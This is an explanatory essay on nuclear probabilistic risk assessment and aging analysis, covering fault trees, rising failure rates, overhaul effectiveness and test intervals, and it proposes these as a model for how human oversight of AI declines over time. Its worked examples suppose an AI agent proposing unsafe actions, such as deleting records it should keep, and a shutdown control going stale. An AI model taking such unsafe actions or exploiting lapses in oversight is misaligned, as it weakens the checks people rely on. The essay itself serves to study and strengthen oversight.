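# Nuclear aging analysis as a model for declining human oversight of AI

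## What does probabilistic risk assessment assume about its safety barriers?

Human oversight of AI means people reviewing, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Organizations rely on it as a safeguard. For example, an AI system drafts a payment or a software change, and a person checks the draft before it takes effect. Organizations usually assume this person will be as reliable after two years as on the first day. That may not be true, because by then the person may be busier, may have come to trust the system, or may no longer do the work by hand.

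Pumps and valves in nuclear plants wear out, maintenance partly restores them, and the risk of an accident changes with both. To estimate that risk, engineers extended probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also known as probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), into aging PSA, in which failure rates rise with a component's age. One could try to model a human reviewer of AI the same way, as a safety barrier whose reliability falls over time and which an organization can partly restore. No established model of that kind appears to exist, so the attempt has to start with ordinary PRA and its assumptions.

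### From a disturbance to core damage

In a PRA, analysts list the ways an accident can happen and estimate how often each will occur. In *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications*, a course they taught at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Calley and Knudsen (2016) define risk, following Kaplan and Garrick (1981), as a set of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. The NRC's short public guide, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describes three levels of study. Level 1 estimates the frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core, Level 2 extends the analysis to the release of radioactivity, and Level 3 extends it to injuries and contaminated land. The NRC's goal for the Level 1 result, the core damage frequency, is less than one event per reactor in 10,000 years. Calley and Knudsen calculate that if 100 plants each run for 40 years at exactly that limit, the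 chance of at least one core damage accident is about one in three.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates accident frequency from a model because nuclear accidents are too rare to count with any precision. Insurers can rely on counts because they have large records of losses. Failures of individual pumps and valves are common enough to count, and PRA uses them to estimate how often the rare accidents will happen. After the Fukushima accidents of 2011, some critics relied on accident counts anyway. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) recounts their complaints that PRA estimates were significantly smaller than simple statistics from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima suggested, and that no PRA had predicted the Fukushima scenario. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought that the first complaint rested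 on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of the models. That defence comes from the regulator that uses the method, and the first complaint in particular deserves more than a dismissal, though it doesn't remove the reason for modeling.

The analysis starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that could lead to an accident, such as a break in a cooling pipe. For each initiating event, the analyst draws an event tree whose headings are the systems and operator actions that could stop the accident, as far as possible in the order the plant would need them. Each of these is a barrier, meaning any equipment, procedure or human check that can stop an accident. At each heading the tree forks into a branch where the barrier works and a branch where it fails. A path from the initiating event to the end of the tree is an accident sequence, and it ends in either safe recovery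 or core damage. The analyst estimates the frequency of every sequence that ends in core damage and adds them up over all the trees to get the core damage frequency.

A tree small enough to do by hand shows the arithmetic. Suppose an installation has one initiating event a year and two barriers. The first barrier has a failure on demand (the probability that it does not work when needed) of 0.01, and the second has 0.05. In 99 cases out of 100 the first barrier ends the matter. A sequence in which the first fails and the second works has a frequency of 1 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 a year, and it too ends safely. Both fail with a frequency of

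1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year,

or one accident in 2,000 years on average.

For a barrier with many parts, probabilities such as the 0.01 and the 0.05 come from a fault tree. The analyst starts with the failure of the barrier and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it, until every branch ends in a basic event, which is a component failure or human error for which data exist or which needs no further breakdown. An OR gate joins events when any one is enough to cause the failure above it, and an AND gate joins events that must all occur.

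Calley and Knudsen use the example of a motor that has to stop on command. A coil trips a breaker, which cuts the motor's power. The coil gets its current from a single direct-current supply through either of two switches. The motor fails to stop if the breaker sticks, the coil fails, the supply fails, or both switches fail to close. They give the breaker and the coil a failure probability of 0.001 each, the supply 0.0001, and each switch 0.01. The estimated probability that the motor fails to stop is 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0022. Each switch is at least ten times as likely to fail as any other part, but together they add only 0.0001 because both must fail at once.

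### Independence

That small contribution depends on the two switches failing independently, and the small event tree above depends on the same assumption about its barriers. Two barriers are independent if the second is just as likely to fail when the first has failed as when it has not. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given* that the first has. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.05 is therefore correct only if the barriers are independent. If the second barrier's failure probability rose to 0.5 whenever the first had failed, the accident frequency would be 0.005 a year, ten times the earlier figure, even though testing each barrier alone would show no change.

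Redundant equipment often violates the assumption that safety barriers fail independently. Two pumps of the same make may share a design flaw, or the same technician may have set both wrongly. Calley and Knudsen analyze a pair of redundant pumps with 47 failures to start in about 15,667 demands, a failure rate of 0.003 per demand. If the pumps were independent, both would fail about 9 times in a million demands. But 10 of the 47 failures had a common cause, and including that share in the calculation raises the figure to about 640 in a million, some 70 times as high. The effect grows with the number of copies. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives an example of three components that each fail once in a thousand times. All three fail together once in a billion times if they are independent, but once in a hundred thousand if only 1 percent of failures have a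 shared cause. Nuclear analysts therefore add common causes to their fault trees as separate events, and a good PRA assumes independence only after someone has looked for exceptions.

### Barriers that wait

Some barriers fail when they start, and for these the analyst divides failures by demands, as with the pumps. Others fail while idle. A backup battery can fail in its cabinet without anyone knowing until the next test or emergency. For such a component, the analyst needs the interval T between tests and the failure rate λ, which is the expected number of failures per hour while the component is still working.

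Just after a successful test the component works. After t further hours the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. So the probability climbs in almost a straight line from zero, just after one test, to λT just before the next, and its average over the interval is half the final height:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2.

A failure is about equally likely at any moment between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Multiplying this average hidden time, T/2, called the exposure time, by the failure rate λ also gives λT/2. With λ = 0.00001 per hour (one failure in about eleven years) and a monthly test (T = 730 hours), the component is unavailable for a fraction 0.0037 of the time. Testing every three months would raise that to 0.011. Testing more often lowers it up to a point, but a component that is out of service for a test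 cannot respond either, so analysts add that lost time as a separate term.

The formula holds only if the test reveals every failure, the repair afterwards restores the component to working order, and λ is the same in the tenth year as in the first.

### Constant rates and a fixed list

PRA normally assumes that a component's failure rate is constant, though Calley and Knudsen acknowledge that this is not strictly true. Engineers draw the failure rate over a component's life as a "bathtub" curve: high at first, while faulty units fail early, then flat for a long middle period, then rising as the component wears out. Most PRAs use the flat part for the plant's whole life. Models with rising rates exist, and *Aging data analysis and risk assessment* uses them in a PRA for the auxiliary feedwater system of an older reactor, but Calley and Knudsen report that analysts do not typically use them.

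There were decent reasons to assume a constant failure rate. Estimating one takes only a count of failures and a count of hours, and much safety equipment rarely fails. To estimate a rate that changes with age, an analyst must also know how old each component was when it failed, and must have enough failures at each age to detect a trend. NASA's handbook mentions a way to include wear-out for those with sufficient time-to-failure data. Calley and Knudsen add that a constant rate may be a fair approximation in a plant that buys good equipment, maintains it extensively and has to test it. Industry data support this at least in part. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, which supplies failure data for American plants, cites trend studies in which industry performance generally improved after the 1980s and early 1990s.

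Radulovich, Vesely and Aldemir (1995) checked this more directly by calculating how aging affects the unavailability of periodically tested components and comparing the results with the value from a constant failure rate. They tried more than 100 combinations of aging pattern and test interval. Unavailability averaged over a test interval or a year differed from the constant-rate value by less than a factor of two in all but one case, and a factor of two lay within the uncertainty of their data. Unavailability just before a test, when the component is least reliable, could differ substantially. A constant rate is therefore a tolerable summary for equipment that someone regularly tests, but these results do not show that the equipment does not age, and they do not support using constant rates for a barrier that nobody tests.

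The other assumption is that the set of barriers in the tree stays fixed. Analysts take the tree's headings from the plant's systems and emergency procedures as they stand when the study begins. Calley and Knudsen count this among the limitations of PRA, which they describe as typically "a snapshot in time". The remedy is a "living" PRA, which analysts revise when hardware, procedures or operating practices change, or when a system is temporarily out for maintenance. New reactor designs must have one. For existing reactors, a fixed list was reasonable because a full model is expensive to build and a plant's main safety systems seldom change without extensive paperwork.

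The list of safety barriers is least reliable where people can change which barriers are available. Calley and Knudsen point out that operators may switch off a safety system that is working. Analysts usually leave all but the simplest of these errors out of the model because they have no good way to list or quantify them.

### Human oversight as a barrier

Nuclear PRAs already include people. Calley and Knudsen begin their treatment of human error from the premise that humans are "in effect, part of the system", and operator actions appear both as headings in event trees and as basic events in fault trees. However, a standby pump's failure probability is calculated from a failure rate and a test interval, whereas NASA's handbook usually treats human error as a probability per act that doesn't depend on time.

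Human oversight of AI takes several forms, and each is a barrier because it can stop a sequence that begins with an AI system doing something unsafe. Approval is the simplest form to model. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file system or a payment account, proposes an action and waits for a person to allow it. Each unsafe proposal is a demand on the barrier, and the barrier fails when the person approves it. The miss probability, q, is the probability of this failure on demand, like the 0.05 in the small tree.

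Reviewing an agent's code or reports works similarly, except that the reviewer judges finished work and a missed error may do no harm for a long time. Like a dead battery, a flaw in approved code can stay hidden for months until some input triggers it.

Someone who watches for alarms is closer to a pump that has to keep running, because this barrier must hold through a whole shift. It can fail because nobody is looking at the screen when the alarm comes, or because the person who sees it takes it for another false one. The power to stop the system is the clearest example of a standby barrier among the four. An organization may hardly ever use it, and in the meantime the person with the access rights may change jobs, or engineers may move the agent to servers that the shutdown procedure does not mention. Suppose, for illustration, that such a fault arises once in two years on average and that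 the organization rehearses a shutdown once a year. The λT/2 formula, a straight-line approximation that is poor for rates this high, gives an unavailability of 0.25. The exact average is 0.21, which still means the stop control would be out of action for more than a fifth of the time. Rehearsing every three months would reduce the unavailability to about 0.06.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting fault trees and event trees to advanced AI. Anyone who does this for human oversight takes on the assumptions above unless they deliberately replace them. In the earlier example, an agent proposes once a year to delete records it should keep. An automated filter misses the proposal with probability 0.01 and a human approver misses it with probability 0.05, so the estimated frequency of wrongful deletion is 0.0005 a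 year. This estimate assumes that the approval step still exists, that the approver looks as hard at a proposal that has passed the filter as at one that hasn't, and that the approver's miss probability, q, stays at 0.05. If q had drifted to 0.20 by the end of the second year, the true frequency would be 0.002 a year, four times the estimate, and the plan would still show 0.0005 until somebody measured the approver again and changed the entry.

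## How do nuclear analysts model wear and the maintenance that offsets it?

To include drift in a PRA, an analyst needs a failure rate that changes with a component's age and a rule for how much of that age an overhaul removes. Nuclear engineers worked on both in the 1980s, as the first commercial reactors got old. Operators of large fossil-fuel plants had already seen availability begin to decline after about ten years, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pointed out in *Safety Aspects of Nuclear Power Plant Ageing* (1990). A reactor that wore in the same way could lose safety as well as output.

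### A failure rate that rises with age

The simplest approach is to add one term to the constant failure rate λ₀:

λ(t) = λ₀ + a·t

Here t is the component's age and a, the aging acceleration, is the yearly increase in its failure rate. If the failure rate of the monthly-tested standby component described earlier grows each year by a tenth of its starting value, both the failure rate and the average unavailability double in ten years, the latter from 0.0037 to 0.0073.

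William Vesely developed a theory for this straight line in a 1987 study for the NRC. Fullwood and Shier's *PRAAGE-1988*, a paper on a computer program for aging analysis, describes the idea as a series of assaults on a component, arriving at random but at a steady average rate, until the component fails. In a simplified version, a valve suffers two damaging events a year on average, and each one it survives adds the same small amount to its failure rate. The valve has been through about 20 events after ten years and about 40 after twenty, so its expected failure rate rises in a straight line from the day of installation. If each event did more harm to a valve that was already weak, the line would curve upwards.

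Records from real plants did not always fit a single straight line. Fullwood and Shier report that pumps and valves needed two connected lines, the first flat and the second rising, and that the turning point and slope varied by component type. The IAEA handles this by setting the aging term to zero before a threshold age. Where corrosion and vibration both act on a component, the analyst can give each its own line and add the two together.

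The IAEA can estimate a without a long history for each component, using the total failure rate, the share of failures caused by aging and the average age at which those failures happened. For motor-driven pumps in American plants, a was 0.00835 per year per year, so the yearly failure rate rises by that amount every year. If aging were the only cause of failure and nobody did any maintenance, the chance of a first failure at age t would follow the curve a·t·e^(−a·t²/2), which peaks at 1/√a. The peak is at about 11 years for the pumps and about 160 years for manual valves, which have a much smaller a. No plant operates for anywhere near 160 years.

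Wear need not follow a straight line, and analysts have two common alternatives. In the exponential model the failure rate grows by a constant percentage each year. In the Weibull model it grows as a power of age. Wolford, Atwood and Roesener, in *Aging Data Analysis and Risk Assessment Development and Demonstration Study*, the auxiliary feedwater analysis mentioned earlier, wrote all three in a common form, where β sets the speed of aging and t₀ is an arbitrary reference age:

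- linear: λ(t) = λ₀(1 + βt)
- exponential: λ(t) = λ₀e^(βt)
- Weibull: λ(t) = λ₀(t/t₀)^β

The linear model is Vesely's, with a = βλ₀. Wolford and colleagues fitted the three models to ten years of maintenance records from two reactor units. The models gave very similar results for the period of the records and for the near future, but they differed in how well they expressed uncertainty. The exponential model did this best and the linear model worst, "being in some ways unusable", so Wolford and colleagues recommended the exponential one.

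In a calculated example, linear and exponential models of a rising failure rate nearly agree for ten years and then diverge. Suppose the linear rate doubles in ten years. An exponential model with the same starting rate and the same expected number of failures over that period grows by about 7.6 percent a year. At year 10 the linear and exponential rates are 2.0 and 2.1 times the starting rate, too close to distinguish using most maintenance records. They are 3.0 and 4.6 times the starting rate at year 20, and 4.0 and 9.9 times at year 30.

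The literature offers no physical basis for preferring any of the three models either, according to *Incorporating Ageing Effects into PSA Applications* (Vrbanic, Szikszai and Basic, 2014), a study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The study used the linear model because much of the earlier work had used it and because the data were too thin for anything more elaborate. As a check, it also ran an exponential model, set to give the same expected number of failures up to that point. That seems a sensible compromise, but the long-range forecast still depends on which curve the analyst picks.

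Failure-rate curves of any shape describe some forms of wear poorly. In flow-accelerated corrosion, for example, moving water thins a pipe from the inside. Analysts who modeled it for the NRC found that a parametric failure rate, such as the linear one, described it incompletely. The pipe wall thins for years and then bursts under pressure, which is closer to a load–capacity model, where a component fails when the load on it exceeds its remaining strength.

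### Three ways a worn component adds to risk

A higher failure rate matters only because it makes accidents more likely. Vrbanic and colleagues started from an existing PSA of a CANDU plant (a Canadian heavy-water design) that had restarted in 2012 after a long refurbishment, and they set t = 0 at the restart. They sorted the plant's worn components into three categories by what happens when one fails. In each category, aging adds λₐ = a·t to the failure rate.

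In the *operating* category the failure itself starts an accident. A steam line ruptures, or the last working train of a cooling system stops. Aging then raises the frequency of an initiating event, and the analyst multiplies by the probability P that this event goes on to damage the core:

added core damage frequency = λₐ × P

In the *standby–demand* category the component has already failed, or is too weak to do its job, and nobody knows. One example in the study is an emergency cooling pipe whose wall has thinned without leaking. An accident happens, the pumps start, the pressure jumps and the pipe breaks just when the plant needs it. Another is a transformer with degraded insulation that short-circuits when all the safety equipment switches on at once. The added risk depends on how long the weakness stays hidden, so the equation gains an exposure time E:

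added core damage frequency = λₐ × E × F

F is the core damage frequency the plant would have with this component out of action. (Strictly, the analyst should subtract the normal frequency from F, but F is usually much larger.) The product λₐ × E corresponds to λT/2 in ordinary PRA, so E is half the interval between tests, though some analysts use the whole interval to be cautious. If the plant never tests or inspects for the condition, E is the whole time since t = 0.

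In the *standby–monitored* category, operators learn of the failure at once. For example, when a storage tank starts to leak, its level gauge drops and an alarm sounds. The equation is the same, but E is now the time until repair. The plant's license allows it to run without the tank for a limited period, and Vrbanic and colleagues use that period as a cautious value for E. If the repair takes longer, they assume the operators shut the reactor down, and they treat the risk during that shutdown as small. They concede that shutdown periods contribute a good deal of risk in ordinary PSAs, but argue that this risk comes from particular plant arrangements that nobody would permit during such a repair.

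The table applies the equations to one worn component, using invented plant figures. Aging has raised its failure rate by 0.00000034 per hour, or about 0.003 per year. The table covers two cases. In the first, the component's failure can start an accident, and one such accident in 10,000 damages the core. In the second, the component is on standby, and the plant's core damage frequency would be 0.001 per year without it.

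| What happens when the component fails | Exposure time | Added core damage events per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| It starts an accident | none | 0.30 |
| It fails unseen, with a test every three months | 1,095 hours | 0.37 |
| An alarm sounds, and repair takes a week | 168 hours | 0.06 |
| It fails unseen, and nobody tests it for 20 years | 175,200 hours | 60 |

The wear is the same in every row, so the last row is 160 times the quarterly-test row only because there were no tests. The rule for untested conditions overstates the risk when aging is linear, because it multiplies the failure rate at year 20 by all 20 years, even though the rate was lower earlier. Summing the rate year by year gives a·t²/2, half as much, so the last figure should be nearer 30, which is still 80 times the result with quarterly tests.

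In the Canadian study, Vrbanic and colleagues often relied on judgment to set exposure times. For standby valves and pumps they usually assumed three months, the time between tests or between switches from one train to the other. They assumed a week for monitored tanks, several years for the containment building (the interval between leak tests), and the remaining life of the plant for concrete foundations. A component could also belong to two categories. A check valve in the service water system can start an accident if it fails in the running train and can fail undetected in the standby train, so it needed two entries in the model.

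These equations treat one worn component at a time, but redundant components wear together, which multiplies the effect. Fullwood and Shier describe a system with three redundant trains that each age at 10 percent a year. Its failure probability is the product of three rising numbers, so it ages at about 30 percent a year. *Transmittal of Research Information Letter* (Beckjord, 1992), a memorandum from the NRC's research director on Vesely's method, describes a real pair of valves in the service water system of a boiling water reactor. Wear in either valve alone added about 11 core damage events per million reactor-years. Wear in both added a further 110, which a ranking of components one by one would have missed.

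### Repair, overhaul and effective age

Reliability engineers distinguish two kinds of maintenance that look alike from the outside. A *minimal repair* gets a failed component running again but leaves its failure rate where it was just before the failure, so the component is "as good as old". An *overhaul* lowers the failure rate, and a complete one leaves the component "as good as new". Old maintenance records rarely described the quality of the work, so Wolford and colleagues treated every replaced component as good as new and every repaired one as good as old.

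Analysts knew that real maintenance is less tidy than their models. A crew may replace one worn part and leave the others, and the IAEA advises modeling each part as a separate component in that case. Better parts can leave a machine better than new, while a faulty part or a careless job can leave it worse than before. Badía, Berrade and colleagues (2026) model this last case in *A mixed non-homogeneous Poisson process to model the quality of maintenance*. Each repair restores operation but leaves the system less reliable than it was before it failed, and they replace the system at a set age or after a set number of failures, whichever comes first.

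A test shows whether a component has failed and ends the exposure time of any failure it reveals, but it does not make the component younger. In the IAEA's formulas, the effect of aging on risk therefore depends, to a first approximation, on the date of the last renewal and not on the date of any test since. An analyst has to track both the time since the last test and the time since the last renewal for each standby component.

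Vrbanic and colleagues describe two ways maintenance can offset aging. A reduction in the rate of degradation makes the yearly increase in failure rate, a, smaller, as might happen if a plant kept its cooling water cleaner. A reduction in age leaves a unchanged, but each overhaul takes off some of the accumulated years, as when a crew replaces worn seals. Either way the failure rate grows more slowly in the long run, but only a reduction in age lowers it immediately, because slowing degradation doesn't repair existing damage.

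Vrbanic and colleagues chose age reduction, in a form called *proportional age reduction*. If x is the time of the last overhaul, then

effective age = t − ρx

and the failure rate is λ₀ + a(t − ρx). The age improvement factor ρ runs from 0, for an overhaul with no effect, to 1, for one that makes the component as good as new. They use "overhaul" broadly, so that it includes an inspection of a pipe followed by replacement of the bad section.

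The study's example assumes an aging acceleration of 0.000000017 failures per hour per year and an overhaul every ten years. Just before the overhaul at year 30, the previous overhaul was at year 20, so for ρ = 0.8 the effective age is 30 − 0.8 × 20 = 14 years. Just after it, x becomes 30 and the effective age falls to 30 − 0.8 × 30 = 6 years. The table gives the results for the study's three values of ρ, with a perfect overhaul and no overhaul as the two limits.

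| ρ | Effective age just before the overhaul (years) | Added failure rate (per hour) | Effective age just after (years) | Added failure rate (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.000000170 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0.000000238 | 6 | 0.000000102 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.000000340 | 15 | 0.000000255 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 0.000000442 | 24 | 0.000000408 |
| 0 | 30 | 0.000000510 | 30 | 0.000000510 |

The failure rate follows a sawtooth pattern over time, rising between overhauls and dropping at each one. When ρ is below 1, each cycle starts at a slightly higher rate than the last. The drops are all the same size because each overhaul removes ρ times the ten years of aging since the previous one. The rest of that aging is permanent, so with ρ = 0.5 the component keeps five years of aging from each decade.

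Martorell, Sanchez and Serradell (1999), in *Age-dependent reliability model considering effects of maintenance and working conditions*, proposed an alternative to proportional age reduction called *proportional age setback*, in which an overhaul removes a fraction ρ of the whole effective age, including what earlier overhauls left behind. With ρ = 0.5 and an overhaul every ten years, the effective age just before each overhaul is 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 years, and it never exceeds 20. Under proportional age reduction it is 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, and it keeps rising. By year 60 the two rules give about 20 and 35 years for the same component. An analyst who reports only that "maintenance removes half the aging" has not said which rule they used. The same ambiguity would arise for a human reviewer, whose refresher course may or may not bring back skills lost several years earlier.

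Both rules are special cases of *virtual age* models, which treat a maintained component as an unmaintained one of a different age. *Imperfect maintenance in a generalized competing risks framework* extends them to plants that combine repairs after failure with preventive work prompted by the component's condition. The repairs and the preventive work are not independent. If a crew overhauls a pump because it has begun to vibrate, the overhaul has probably prevented a failure that was about to happen, and an analyst who treats its date as unrelated to the pump's condition will misjudge the wear.

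### Counting maintenance only once

Failure records come from plants that were doing maintenance all along, so the rates estimated from them already include its effect. Fullwood and Shier therefore left test and maintenance out of their program. To model it explicitly, they would first have had to remove its influence from the data, and they described the problem as very complex. Wolford and colleagues also left maintenance implicit, and warned against using their approach for distant extrapolation, where changes in maintenance would have to be modeled separately.

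Vrbanic and colleagues did include maintenance, and corrected for the overlap. Their λ₀ is an average from the plant's earlier operation, with its old failures and old overhauls, so it belongs at mid-height on the saw's teeth and not at the bottom. They shifted the whole curve down by half the height of a tooth, which is aρT/2 for an interval T between overhauls. The algebra then has a neat result. Once the teeth are smoothed out, the increase in the failure rate is simply

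a(1 − ρ)t

For pumps outside the service water system, the analysts assumed an acceleration of 10 percent of λ₀ a year and a ρ of 0.95. After 20 years, the smoothed failure rate is up by 10 percent, whereas without maintenance it would have tripled. Lowering ρ to 0.90 doubles the increase to 20 percent. Overhauling the pumps twice as often would reduce the swings in failure rate between overhauls and lower its average level, but the upward trend would stay the same. Under this model, only better overhauls, meaning a higher ρ, can flatten the trend.

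The plant results in the study were very sensitive to ρ, which Vrbanic and colleagues did not measure. For components already in the PSA, they assigned 0.95 or 0.90 according to a ranking of how effective the maintenance was, and justified these high values by saying that inspection techniques had improved since the 1980s. They also limited a to 15 percent per year where the data suggested something higher. They reasoned that at 15 percent a failure rate would rise by about half in three years and double in about six, and that any operating plant would see this in its test results and act. That is plausible for a pump tested every month, but it means that the analysts assumed part of the plant's good performance.

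Analysts can use such a model to compare maintenance programs even when its values are uncertain. Beckjord describes a base program, in which a plant performs its required tests and replaces components only when they fail, and two programs that add work on the components that matter most to risk. One of these tests 14 emergency cooling valves every 6 months instead of every 18 and installs new valves every five years. The other also improves the monthly tests of the diesel generators and replaces three check valves and some actuation equipment at 20 years. For the pressurized water reactor in this exercise, core damage frequency under the base program followed a sawtooth pattern with large spikes. According to Beckjord's enclosure, the spikes suggest that components were replaced too seldom.

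### When the test itself causes wear

Each test also wears the equipment, so testing more often is not always better. A diesel generator that starts cold and runs up to full load each month suffers some of the same stress as in an emergency, and the IAEA lists "excessive testing" among the causes of lost function, along with corrosion and improper maintenance.

*Age-dependent models for evaluating risks and costs of surveillance and maintenance* (Martorell, Muñoz and Serradell, 1996) models tests and maintenance as changing a component's age by an amount that depends on how effective the maintenance is. *Unavailability model for demand-caused failures of safety components*, a later paper by Martorell, Martón and colleagues, adds the stress that each demand puts on a standby component, so that analysts can count the harm a test does as well as its benefits.

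A much simpler formula than theirs is enough to show how a best test interval arises. Suppose each test adds a small amount d to the probability that the component will fail to start next time. After t hours with a test every T hours, there have been t/T tests. Each one also takes the component out of service for τ hours. Leaving aside any fixed chance of a failed start, the unavailability is

d·t/T + λT/2 + τ/T

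The first and last terms shrink as the interval gets longer, and the middle one grows. The sum is lowest when

T = √(2(τ + d·t)/λ)

For the component in the earlier example, with λ = 0.00001 per hour, assume that each test takes two hours and adds 0.00005 to the probability of a failed start. The table gives the unavailability after ten years of testing at a fixed interval.

| Test interval | Wear from tests | Hidden failures | Out of service for tests | Total |
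|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0261 | 0.0008 | 0.0119 | 0.039 |
| 1 month | 0.0060 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 | 0.012 |
| 47 days (the best) | 0.0039 | 0.0057 | 0.0018 | 0.011 |
| 3 months | 0.0020 | 0.0110 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| 1 year | 0.0005 | 0.0438 | 0.0002 | 0.045 |

Weekly tests are almost as bad as yearly ones. Any interval from one to three months works about equally well, which helps because d is not known precisely. Without wear from testing, the best interval would be 26 days. With that wear, it is 47 days at year 10, and an overhaul that removed 80 percent of the wear then would shorten it to 32. Wear from calendar age instead raises the failure rate λ, so the component needs more frequent tests as it gets older.

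The result depends on what kind of damage the tests do. Suppose each test instead raises the rate of hidden failures by an amount w. The rate after t hours is λ + w·t/T, and multiplying by T/2 gives λT/2 + w·t/2, so the wear term no longer depends on T. More frequent tests do more damage, but they find the resulting failures sooner, and the two effects cancel exactly. An analyst who knows only that testing causes wear therefore cannot say whether the plant should test less often.

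Martorell, Martón and colleagues also include the efficiency of the tests, because a test may not reveal every failure. Suppose the monthly test in the example catches 90 percent of hidden failures and the other 10 percent stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. Ignoring wear and test time, the failures the test can catch contribute 0.0033 to the average unavailability over the decade, while those it misses contribute 0.044 because their average exposure time is five years. Testing every two weeks instead of every month would cut the total by less than 4 percent. To reduce the contribution from the failures the test misses, the plant would need a different test or an earlier overhaul.

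## How far can the results of aging analysis be trusted?

The formulas for wear and maintenance have rarely been tested on a whole plant. Vrbanic and colleagues believed that their Canadian study was among the first to build aging into a complete PSA of a specific plant. The reactor ran from 1983 to 2008, was refurbished, and restarted in 2012. They projected its risk for the 20 years after the restart, but considered even that too long for a prediction.

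### A Canadian reactor over 20 years

The study covered 37 categories of equipment and structures, from pumps and batteries to cables and concrete. Each category needed an aging acceleration, but the plant had almost no records to estimate one from. Vrbanic and colleagues therefore took values from studies of other reactor types, adjusted them where they could find a trend from CANDU plants, and applied most of them as percentages to the plant's own failure rates. They called the results "pseudo plant specific". One source was a 1988 database that the NRC had commissioned from experts to decide which components deserved more research. Beckjord warned in 1992 that the database had large uncertainties.

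The accelerations for equipment already in the PSA ranged from 1 to 15 percent a year. Air handling units, batteries, motor-operated valves, solenoid valves and tanks would have exceeded 15 percent without the analysts' cap.

They based the age improvement factor, ρ, on an earlier phase of the project, which had rated aging management as fully effective, partially effective or not effective. For active equipment such as pumps and valves, they set ρ to 0.95 for "partially effective" and 0.90 for "not effective", so even an overhaul with the lowest rating was assumed to remove 90 percent of a pump's accumulated aging. They justified this by arguing that frequent maintenance would expose poor work and lead to corrections. For passive items such as cables and pipes, the same two ratings became 0.75 and 0.5, and for foundations and most concrete they assumed that maintenance removed no aging.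 The table gives some of the inputs and the resulting rise in failure rate.

| Equipment | Aging acceleration | ρ | Rise in failure rate after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat exchangers, transformers | 1% a year | 0.95 | 1% |
| Pumps, circuit breakers | 10% a year | 0.95 | 10% |
| Most motor-operated valves | 15% a year | 0.95 | 15% |
| Motor-operated valves in the service water system | 15% a year | 0.90 | 30% |
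| Cables of one system | 0.0000000024 per hour per year | 0.75 | 0.000000012 per hour |
| Expansion joints of one system | 0.00000003 per hour per year | 0.5 | 0.0000003 per hour |

The last two rows have no percentages because the original PSA contained no failure rates for these items. The analysts had to add new basic events for them, which made the starting risk slightly higher than in the original PSA.

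They then calculated two measures of risk at restart, 10 years and 20 years, both in events per million reactor-years. The first was core damage frequency, which the study calls severe core damage frequency. The second was large release frequency, which covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity.

| | At restart | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage, reactor at power | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
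| Severe core damage, reactor shut down | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Severe core damage, total | 17.8 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Large release, total | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.202 |

Total core damage frequency rose by 22 percent at 10 years and 47 percent at 20. Large release frequency rose by 15 percent at 10 years and 31 percent at 20. About nine-tenths of the 20-year increase in core damage frequency came from accidents that begin while the reactor is at power.

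The main cause was cable failure, which is unlikely but can have very large consequences. By year 20, the leading accident combinations were a total loss of service water, which cools equipment throughout the plant, together with a cable failure on one of the buses that distribute Class I power, the plant's direct-current supply. The cable failure rate in the table is about one failure in 9,500 years for each system, but an earlier analysis of the plant found that core damage frequency would be 526 times higher without Class I power. Vrbanic and colleagues had no cable failure data, so they had to assume the rates, which they thought might be too high. Cable aging at this plant is therefore worth investigating, but the study is not evidence that cables are its largest aging problem.

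A more general finding was that active equipment still matters in aging studies. Some analysts leave out pumps and valves because plants test and overhaul them regularly. Vrbanic and colleagues objected that some wear remains after even the best overhaul, and that even a complete replacement must be joined to the old plant with new welds or wiring contacts.

### What moved the answer

As a check, Vrbanic and colleagues also ran their analysis with exponential failure rates. Core damage frequency then rose by 59 percent over 20 years instead of 47 percent, so the final figure was 8 percent higher. Large release frequency was 6 percent higher. The choice of curve made little difference over this period, although much of the literature on aging models is about that choice.

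Maintenance mattered far more. For active equipment, the analysts lowered ρ from 0.95 to between 0.7 and 0.8, and from 0.90 to between 0.4 and 0.6. For passive items they used 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3. They concluded that the at-power core damage frequency at 20 years could increase by an order of magnitude. They used these values to test the result's sensitivity and did not claim that the plant's maintenance was this poor. Even so, an overhaul could plausibly remove only three-quarters of the wear.

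No single pump's failure rate changes that much. At 10 percent a year and a ρ of 0.75, the rate after 20 years is 1.5 times its starting value, compared with 1.1 times in the main study. The plant's total can rise further because an accident sequence multiplies several failure probabilities, and a lower ρ raises many of them at once. The difference could change a decision, since the main study's at-power figure of 18.5 per million reactor-years is well below the NRC's goal of 100 per million, but a tenfold increase would raise it to 185.

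An organization that modeled its human reviewers of AI with the same formulas should expect a similar problem. Its long-term estimate would probably depend less on the shape of the decline than on how much ability a refresher course restores, which it may not have measured.

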